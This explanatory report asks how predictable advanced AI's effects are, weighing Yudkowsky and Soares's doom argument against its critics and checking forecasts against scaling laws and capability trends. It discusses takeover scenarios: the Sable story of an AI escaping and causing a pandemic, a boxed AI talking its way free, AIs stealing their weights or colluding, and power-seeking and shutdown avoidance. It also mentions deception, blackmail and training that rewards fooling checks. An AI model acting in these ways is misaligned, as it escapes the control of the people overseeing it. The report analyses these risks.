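# How predictable the outcome of advanced AI is, and what that implies for confidence in catastrophe or safety

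## The question, the positions and the terms

Forecasts of what advanced artificial intelligence will do to humanity range from near-certain extinction to near-certain benefit. Most concern superintelligence, an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting what one will do. Anyone who confidently forecasts either a bad or a good outcome should therefore explain how they could know.

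The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Yudkowsky led its founding in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. The central claim of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They limit this claim to AI built under those conditions, and they think people could still avoid the disaster by choosing not to build it. They propose a worldwide ban on AI development beyond current levels, backed by treaties, verification and, if all else fails, military force.

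That summary of the remedy comes from a hostile review, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, whose title flatly states the opposite forecast. The reviewer is a little less sure in a comment under another reply to the book, granting that nobody can be 100% sure a well-raised AI won't become a psychopath. Other optimists are more careful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, admits that AI poses problems nobody can solve today, but separates those that people can rationally expect to solve from the rest. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) argues that catastrophe is easy to imagine but needs a great many things to go wrong without exception. A simpler optimism holds that AI models will do what people train them to do, and that a rebellion could no more arise in them than in a robot vacuum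 cleaner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes and rejects that view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and complains that many US policymakers seem to see nothing to worry about.

A third group says that nobody can know. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), points out that when people began using the printing press or fossil fuels, no one had any real idea what would follow, and he recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI as well. He still urges society to go ahead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), replies that Cowen inferred "it'll be fine" from "we can't predict anything", an error Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy.

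Many people fit none of these descriptions, including two who will come up often. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, grants that nobody can be certain AI won't cause extinction. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he objects to inferring near-certain doom from that uncertainty. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Amodei thinks misalignment is a real risk, though neither inevitable nor even probable on first principles, and calls humanity's odds good if it acts "decisively and carefully". Both men can loosely be called optimists, but neither puts the danger near zero.

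The dispute predates current AI systems. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson debated online whether AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities. Goertzel's essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" appeared in October 2010. Four years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the pessimists' worries an academic form. Miles Brundage notes in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. In a long review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) complained that arguments that disaster was possible were repeatedly treated as arguments that it was likely. Cowen and Alexander had their exchange in 2023, after GPT-4 had made the subject feel less remote. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was released in the United States on 16 September 2025 (MIRI, *"If Anyone Builds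 It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, 2025), and Goertzel answered it the same year. Amodei's essay followed on 26 January 2026 (Jeremy Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026).

Three claims run through all this, usually tangled together:

- People can assess the risk by studying the stages through which AI systems come into being, asking at each one what it does to a system's abilities and aims.
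- Pessimists neglect those stages and argue from abstractions instead.
- If nobody can predict the outcome, confident optimism has as little support as confident pessimism.

Either claim could be true without the other. Pessimists might ignore the stages and lose nothing, if the stages hold no useful information. Or they might know the stages well and think them irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares lean toward the second position. Their *Resources for Introduction* gives the title of their book's introduction as "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and the idea is that one can sometimes predict where a process ends without predicting the route. There is also some tension between studying the stages and calling the outcome unpredictable. Whatever the stages reveal about the outcome makes it more predictable, and to that extent weakens the premise of the claim about optimism. Anyone who holds both claims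 therefore has to say how much the stages reveal.

### How developers make a model

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer choosing each one, by adjusting them slightly, over and over, so that the outputs score better on some measure. Amodei says this is more like growing something than building it, and his opponents agree. A blurb on MIRI's release page describes the artificial brains in Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "grown, not crafted", and *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Reed Albergotti, 2025) reports their view that making AI is closer to alchemy than to science.

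In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and other data, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. This is about 0.7 if the model gave that fragment a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Lowering the average penalty across trillions of fragments requires the weights to capture grammar, facts, styles of reasoning and a good deal about the kinds of people who write.

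The result can continue almost any text, but it isn't yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, with a character and limits the developer has chosen. Typically the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on judgements by people or other AI models about which of two answers is better.

In reinforcement learning on long tasks, the developer gives the model a job with many steps, such as writing a program, and lets it try repeatedly. An automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests, scores each attempt, and training makes the sequences of actions that scored well more likely in future. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to demonstrate the right method, but an attempt that fools the check earns the same reward as one that does the job properly. Companies often count this work as part of post-training. This report treats it separately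 because the standard argument that AI will come to seek power, as Amodei recounts it, depends on training of this kind. According to that argument, a system rewarded for reaching many different goals may pick up the habit of acquiring power, which is useful for nearly all of them.

Deployment means putting the finished model to use. The weights normally stay fixed, but software around the model can turn its outputs into actions by connecting it to a browser, a command line, a company's files or other copies of itself. Deployment can therefore change what a model is able to do, and so how much harm a given flaw can cause.

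### Two meanings of "developmental stage"

In 2010, before large language models existed, Goertzel wrote about learning from early stages, by which he meant a succession of whole systems. His essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carries, proposes building "artificial toddlers", scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technology. When Amodei writes about what pre-training and post-training do, he means steps in making one model. From here on, this report uses *system generation* for Goertzel's sense of "stage" and *training stage* for Amodei's.

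An argument about training stages can fail when applied to generations of models, and vice versa. If researchers showed that post-training reliably gives today's models a decent character, that result would carry over to a later generation only if developers made that generation in a similar way and the effect survived a large increase in ability. If five generations in a row each behaved better than the last, the trend wouldn't reveal which part of the training had produced the improvement, or whether it would last once a developer changed the training method. Goertzel doubts that scaled-up language models will ever amount to AGI and is building a different kind of system, so in his view the generation that matters most may never go through today's training stages.

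Studying generations also takes time, which a hard takeoff might not allow. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to respond to. The usual mechanism is self-improvement. Yudkowsky gave a simplified version in a 1996 essay, which Goertzel's 2015 review quotes and parts of which Yudkowsky has since repudiated. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of research work, and AIs running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. The first three doublings take three and a half years, and the infinitely many that follow all happen in the last six months. Real computers would hit physical limits well before that, and thinking faster isn't the same as thinking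 better. Still, the example shows why someone might expect the time for careful study to end abruptly.

Amodei says a milder loop is already under way. He says AI writes much of the code at Anthropic, and in January 2026 he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. That would not yet be a hard takeoff, but it would link the two kinds of stage, because one generation of AI systems would run the training stages of the next.

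### Catastrophe, misalignment and probability

*Catastrophe* here means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, brought about by AI. This definition leaves out some of what people reasonably fear from AI. Amodei lists five kinds of risk: AI systems acting on hostile aims of their own, people using AI for mass destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and side effects of very rapid change. A dictatorship sustained by AI would be dreadful, but it falls outside the definition because people would still be in charge. Mass unemployment falls outside it too. Someone can therefore give catastrophe a probability near zero and still expect AI to do serious harm this century. Goertzel, for one, worries about job losses leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns before superintelligence arrives.

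*Misalignment* means a system's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. Its severity varies. Amodei's list of behaviours that developers have already seen includes flattery, laziness, deception and blackmail, and most of these have come nowhere near threatening human survival. Misalignment would end in catastrophe only if the system were also capable enough to achieve its aims and persistent enough to keep pursuing them, and if people failed to stop it. Much of the disagreement is over whether superintelligence would bring about those further conditions more or less automatically.

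The writers have different machines in mind, which makes their views harder to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about superintelligence. Amodei writes about "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is already alarming, but if he seems calmer than the pessimists, it may be partly because he is writing about a different system.

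For a coin toss or a car crash, a probability can summarise how often something has happened. There are no past superintelligences to count, so the probabilities in this debate are *degrees of belief*, which measure how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Alexander's figure of 33% for human extinction from AI is one example. People can test a forecaster's degrees of belief across many predictions, by checking whether about a third of the events given 33% happen, but the outcome of one unrepeatable event cannot show that 33% was the right number for it.

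The probabilities of successive steps in an argument also multiply. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen says a reasonable person could put the probability that smart machines bootstrap themselves into far smarter ones anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. For the next step, in which the world changes beyond recognition, he allows 0.2 to 0.9. The product is 0.02 at the low ends and 0.81 at the high ends. By this standard, two people can be reasonable at every step, yet one can conclude that the outcome is very unlikely and the other that it is likely.

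*Confident pessimism* gives catastrophe a probability near one if people build advanced AI with anything like present methods, and *confident optimism* gives it a probability near zero. Because both probabilities depend on that condition, a confident pessimist can give catastrophe a much lower overall probability. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might put catastrophe at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, see a 40% chance that anyone will, and see no danger otherwise. Their overall probability would be 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%, which is not far from Alexander's number, although he attached no such condition to his. They would still be about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares about what happens if superintelligence is built.

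## Predicting an outcome without predicting the path to it

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that forecasting breaks down once minds greater than ours exist. He called their arrival a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought the aftermath could be pretty bad, with human extinction one of several possibilities.

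Vinge had run into this difficulty earlier, when writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about smarter minds, quotes his account of trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what a vastly smarter character would think of, an author would have to be that smart already.

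Vinge didn't apply this strictly. If he had, it would have ruled out both confident pessimism and confident optimism. In the same essay he argued that people could never keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He predicted that the machine would escape without predicting what advice it would use.

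Vinge later made a milder version of the claim. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on a mailing list, he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. Hal Finney pointed out that insects can predict a little of what people do, even though they don't understand human society. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans trying to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have done well by living with us. If superintelligence is to people as people are to insects, we may still be able to make some simple predictions about it.

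### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly accept that much of the future is a *hard call*, which nobody can predict, but argue that some facets are *easy calls*, which anyone with enough knowledge can get right. Quirk quotes their two main examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. If you play the lottery tomorrow, you will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers you'll pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

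In a lottery where players choose six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so one ticket has about a one in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. For the ice example, suppose a 20-gram cube at 0°C is put into 250 grams of water at 80°C, and no heat is exchanged with the room. Melting the cube takes about 6,700 joules, and the water could give up more than 80,000 joules before it cooled to 0°C. The cube therefore melts, and the water settles near 68°C whatever paths the molecules take. A 300-gram block would only partly melt.

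In the passage that Quirk quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that all the uncertainty "adds up" to a strong prediction. This is slightly misleading, because the forecaster predicts that the ice will melt from the two weights, the temperatures and the conservation of energy. Ignorance about the molecules doesn't affect that prediction. For the lottery, the forecaster knows how many tickets are possible and that each is equally likely to win. An easy call about AI would need comparable knowledge.

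In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler describes easy calls as predictions about the state a system settles into, whatever path it follows. He also lists the substantial hard calls that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to be able to make. They give no date for superintelligence, and they don't say whether it will come from larger language models or a new approach, or what steps it would take to defeat humanity.

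### What a chess rating can predict

Chess offers a case where one can put a number on the outcome. Players' ratings rise and fall with their results, and the Elo formula turns the gap D between two ratings into the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. With equal ratings the formula gives 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. (An expected score of 0.99 doesn't have to mean a 99% chance of winning, since 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games would produce it too.)

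The formula doesn't include the moves. Suppose the weaker player could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, which is generous. The chance of guessing every move in a forty-move game would be 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. So the weaker player can be nearly sure of the result with almost no chance of predicting all the moves that lead to it.

It is possible to know a lot about how something will end while knowing little about each step. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. At every turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines. But a surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something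 you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You'd expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue, because you know that Deep Blue selects moves for their tendency to win.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that predicting an outcome without predicting the path to it requires knowing what an agent wants and how capable it is. He can predict the result of Kasparov's game against a lesser grandmaster because he knows that Kasparov is very good and wants to win. Likewise, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns a friend will take while driving to the airport, but can predict the arrival, provided the visitor knows that the friend wants to get there, can plan, and knows the roads.

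Predicting that a strong chess player will win requires knowing both its skill and its aim. A superintelligence would be highly skilled by definition, but nobody can look up its aims as one looks up the rules of chess. The chess case therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but doesn't show whether that would be fatal to us.

Another, smaller problem with the analogy is that Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and humanity has played none against superintelligences. The figure of 0.99 therefore shows what kind of prediction is possible, but it doesn't estimate our chances.

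### The condition for an easy call

The ice and lottery predictions are sound because, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "we know where almost all paths lead". The probability of an outcome is the sum, over all possible paths, of each path's probability multiplied by the chance that it ends in that outcome. This sum is close to one only if the paths that end elsewhere have very little total probability.

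Friction slows a ball rolling in a smooth bowl until it comes to rest at the bottom. Someone can predict where it will stop without knowing where it started or how hard it was pushed.

Suppose instead that the ground has two hollows with a ridge between them, and the ball moves slowly enough to stay in whichever hollow it enters. A ball that starts a centimetre to the left of the ridge ends up in the left hollow, and one that starts a centimetre to the right ends up in the right. If you know only that the ball started within two metres of the ridge on either side, with every spot equally likely, each hollow has a probability of one half. If the possible starting points run from half a metre left of the ridge to three and a half metres right, again equally likely, the right-hand hollow has a probability of 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Knowing more about where the ball started therefore helps you predict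 where it ends up, which it didn't in the bowl.

A pinball machine is closer to most real cases. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it strikes a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. The path is therefore unpredictable in principle. Yet as a reader objected in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Other readers answered that a ball sometimes sticks in a faulty machine and that a good player can keep it up for a long time, so even a very reliable tendency can be interrupted.

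A forecaster may also be wrong about the shape of the ground. Suppose you are 90% sure that there is only one hollow, and think that if there are two, the ball is equally likely to end in either. Your probability that it ends in the hollow you know about should then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. Knowing more precisely how balls roll would not raise that figure, because you would need a better survey of the ground.

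For AI, the convergence condition is hard to meet. Catastrophe has to follow whether the first superintelligence is a scaled-up language model or a design nobody has thought of yet, and whether it is built by a careful company, a careless one or a government. It also has to follow whether people ignore every warning or spend a decade regulating AI, recovering from accidents and using weaker systems to study stronger ones.

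Yudkowsky and Soares do narrow the range by limiting their claim to techniques remotely like today's. That makes the claim easier to defend, but how much easier depends on what "remotely like" covers. If a developer found a reliable way to give AI systems decent aims, and it still counted as a technique like today's, then at least one path covered by the claim would avoid catastrophe. But if any method that worked would count as a new technique, the claim is true by definition and gives no information about how likely developers are to find such a method.

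The same condition applies to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the Earth. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that other versions of the story would end the same way, but they don't predict this particular path, because even a few plausible choices make any one path unlikely. For instance, twenty plot points with an 80% chance each would have about a 1% chance of all happening. A critic who finds one episode far-fetched therefore hasn't refuted their prediction, though the story itself is little evidence that other paths would lead to the same outcome.

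### The premises behind the AI case

Three premises are meant to explain why different paths would lead to the same outcome. The companion page *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* sets out much of the argument by chapter, and Adler summarizes all of it.

**Training doesn't fix an AI's aims.** Developers reward behaviour, and many different inner aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts a comparison with evolution. Natural selection got early humans to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. On this view, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want a substitute for human welfare, roughly as humans came to want sucralose in place of sugar. Whether current training leaves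 aims this undetermined is partly an empirical question about the stages of training.

**Resources help with almost any aim.** In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares consider three deliberately silly goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. Factories would help with all of them, by making computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. Staying in operation would help too, since an AI that has been shut down can't pursue its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) had earlier called this idea instrumental convergence, and paired it with the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI would want to build a great deal of infrastructure. They consider this easy to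 predict, even though the AI's exact preferences are hard to predict.

Adler explains why this argument still applies to an AI whose tastes are all modest except for one that can never be satisfied. Say an AI's satisfaction is the sum of two terms, one that stops rising at 10 units of some resource and one that keeps rising without limit. Once it has 10 units, more resources still raise the total through the second term. People would then be in the way, because they use resources themselves and could train a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the way humans destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, without any ill will towards the animals.

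**A superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over people.** It could think much faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and use technology that they didn't know was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. They think the outcome is easy to predict, though they admit that it is hard to predict how the attack would come. Readers can accept part of this argument without expecting extinction. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a lab at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage, but doubts that intelligence makes enough difference for it to kill everyone.

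The argument depends most on the premise about aims. An advantage in ability makes an AI dangerous only if it has some reason to use the advantage against people, and an AI that cared about them could use it on their behalf. Many aims would lead to conflict because resources are useful for achieving them, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that factories don't help with every possible goal. The argument also requires that the AI have no aim that would restrain it, such as a settled unwillingness to take what people need. It therefore depends on training failing to produce such restraint under nearly every developer and method. The chess analogy doesn't support this claim, because in chess the aim is known from the start.

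The post *IABIED misc discussion thread* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's parable of aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most alien species probably wouldn't choose homes that all contained a large prime number of stones, and that this is an easy call, like predicting that a lottery ticket will lose. They apply the same reasoning to powerful AIs. How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on how many possible minds are friendly, and on whether training picks among possible minds in anything like the way a lottery machine picks numbers.

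They also say that getting an AI's values close to human values wouldn't be good enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they imagine a superintelligence with nearly all human values except the love of novelty, which would steer towards a future that repeated the same "best" day forever. They don't consider this outcome plausible, but it shows that there are at least two convergence claims, one that nearly all paths lead somewhere people would regret and another that nearly all of them lead to everyone's death. People in that future would be alive, but if they couldn't change course they would have permanently lost control of the future, which is also a catastrophe as defined above. Evidence that an AI's values would come out slightly wrong supports the claim about regret much more directly than the claim about death in the book's title.

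### Is the future both unknowable and knowable?

Eric Lamb, among others, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent, because they treat a superintelligence's aims and methods as unknowable when explaining why developers can't control it, yet claim to know what the outcome will be.

The charge of contradiction fails. They say nobody can know which aims the AI will have, when it will arrive or how it would win, but that people can know whether anyone would survive. A person can be ignorant of the first three and sure of the last. A reader commenting on a later repost of *Belief in Intelligence* gave an example with coins. If you toss a fair coin a thousand times, any particular sequence of heads and tails has a chance of about one in 10^301, yet the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads is more than 99.8%.

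But a consistent argument can still be wrong. An optimist could say, just as consistently as a pessimist, that nobody knows which inventions AI will bring or who will make them, but that nearly every path leads to abundance. The two claims can't both be true, so each side has to show that the paths converge where it says they do.

A better objection, close to Lamb's, starts from the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for not knowing an AI's aims, which is that nobody understands what training puts into it. If so, how do they know it doesn't put in some concern for humans? In the ice example, we don't know what individual molecules will do, but we understand heat very well. With AI, the ignorance seems to extend to the part of the theory needed to predict the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that concern for humans is a small target, and that a process nobody understands is unlikely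 to hit it by accident. This reply has some force, but it assumes something about how training selects aims. Ignorance alone can't justify that assumption, just as someone who knows nothing about where a ball started or what the ground looks like can't assume there is only one basin it could roll into.

Even well-founded easy calls sometimes fail. One that Quirk collects from the book is that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed in 1972. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope.

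### What reviewers make of the convergence premise

Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, or that it wouldn't serve its creators. He also thinks the ice-cube passage hints at a confidence close to what we have in natural laws. This makes no practical difference to him, because he would oppose building superintelligence whether the probability of disaster were 10%, 50% or 90%.

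Adler similarly thinks that controlling superintelligence will be harder than he had supposed, because of the history of space probes and nuclear reactors, where engineers with huge budgets still failed at things they had to get right the first time. He isn't fully sure that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are correct, but he doesn't think certainty is the right standard, since even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be outlandish to tolerate. That may well be a good reason to stop. But a forecaster could reach 2% while believing that almost all paths avoid catastrophe, so Adler's review supports much of Yudkowsky and Soares's policy but not their near-certainty.

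Some sympathetic readers question whether strange aims would lead to disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares an AI's motives with the vision of image-recognition systems, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough for real use. An AI with alien motives might similarly refuse to seize power reliably. The essay still calls relying on this extremely dangerous.

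The most direct challenge is Jakub Kraus's (2025) review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus thinks nobody has settled how hard it is to give AI systems the right aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. He finds the Sable story weak where it assumes the world won't adapt. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He thinks details like these could affect whether a path leads to catastrophe. Better security might stop an AI from stealing its own weights, cheap models could monitor its messages for signs of malice, and billions of other capable AI agents might resist a takeover by one of them.

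Kraus reports Yudkowsky and Soares's replies that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks, that the other AI agents might collude and leave people out, and that methods which worked on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system strong enough to do it. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between the weaker systems and the first dangerous one. If ability rises gradually, developers may get many chances to correct their methods, and development could lead to at least two different outcomes.

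Kraus also reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. For Adler's three claims to have a 99.5% chance of all being true, each would need to be about 99.8% likely, if each had the same probability given the earlier ones. At 90% each, the chance that all three are true would be 73%. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's confidence premature, and says it is also far too early for the sceptics to declare victory.

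## How well AI systems have been predicted so far

Enough forecasts about AI have now passed their target dates to be checked against what happened. Some concern overall capability, such as how much better the best model will be in a year. Others concern when a model will first have a particular ability, such as solving very hard maths problems. A third kind concerns a model's behaviour in situations its developers didn't train it for, and what aims that behaviour might reflect. Forecasters have done best on overall capability and worst on behaviour, though they have made sizeable errors about capability too.

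### Overall capability

The most reliable forecasts in the field concern the average penalty in pre-training, known as the *loss*. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimates a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict text perfectly. From more than 400 training runs, the paper estimated E at about 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163,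 or about 1.94. Making the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Developers can fit the constants on cheap runs and then estimate the loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

The loss falls reliably as size, data and computing increase, but a lower loss doesn't always bring better performance on tasks people care about, as *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains. In the example, the model's typical probability for the correct next fragment rises from about 14% to about 16%. That increase doesn't show whether the model has learned to write a sound contract or whether it would deceive the client.

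*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to practical work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

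The growth has been roughly exponential, so METR summarises it as a doubling time. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of T days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/T) each year, which is about 3.6 at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. Someone who projected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon forward at one doubling every seven months would have correctly expected growth, but only to about two and a half hours by November 2025. The table shows more than five. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but that closes only part of the gap.

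Checking the trend has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the tests can't show how long a task would have to be before it started to fail. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every new model.

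*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a single score that combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A later Epoch AI analysis finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

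A forecast that extended the earlier slope would have been about 14 points too low within two years, or roughly a year's progress at the new pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, by 40%, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is an artifact of one index. Individual scores are fairly uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is nearly three months' progress, and Epoch warns against relying on estimates from before 2023.

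### Particular abilities and their dates

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that as models get larger, their loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, appears abruptly. The same year Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases under the name *emergent abilities*, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), these abilities are hard to forecast because performance looks the same at all the smaller scales, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

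Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 90%. Someone who grades only whole answers would therefore see a sudden jump, even though counting correct digits would have shown the improvement earlier.

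*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity in how performance changes with scale but don't eliminate it, and cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others the results rise and then fall, jump about, or show no trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* adds that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental set-up can alter the relationship between scale and performance so much that the fitted formula no longer applies. When researchers control those things, accuracy often follows a simple curve as the amount of computing increases, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Actual developers train their models in many different ways, and the curve then often no longer holds.

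*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same *perplexity* have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between. In the scaling example, it falls from about 6.9 to 6.1. After testing one model at a given perplexity, a developer has a good idea of what the next model at that level can do. But the first model to reach that level can still surprise everybody, and the dispute about superintelligence is largely about a first model.

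### Forecasts that have come due

People can forecast AI abilities without a formula, by studying past results and using judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 where the organisers gave its score.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
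|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
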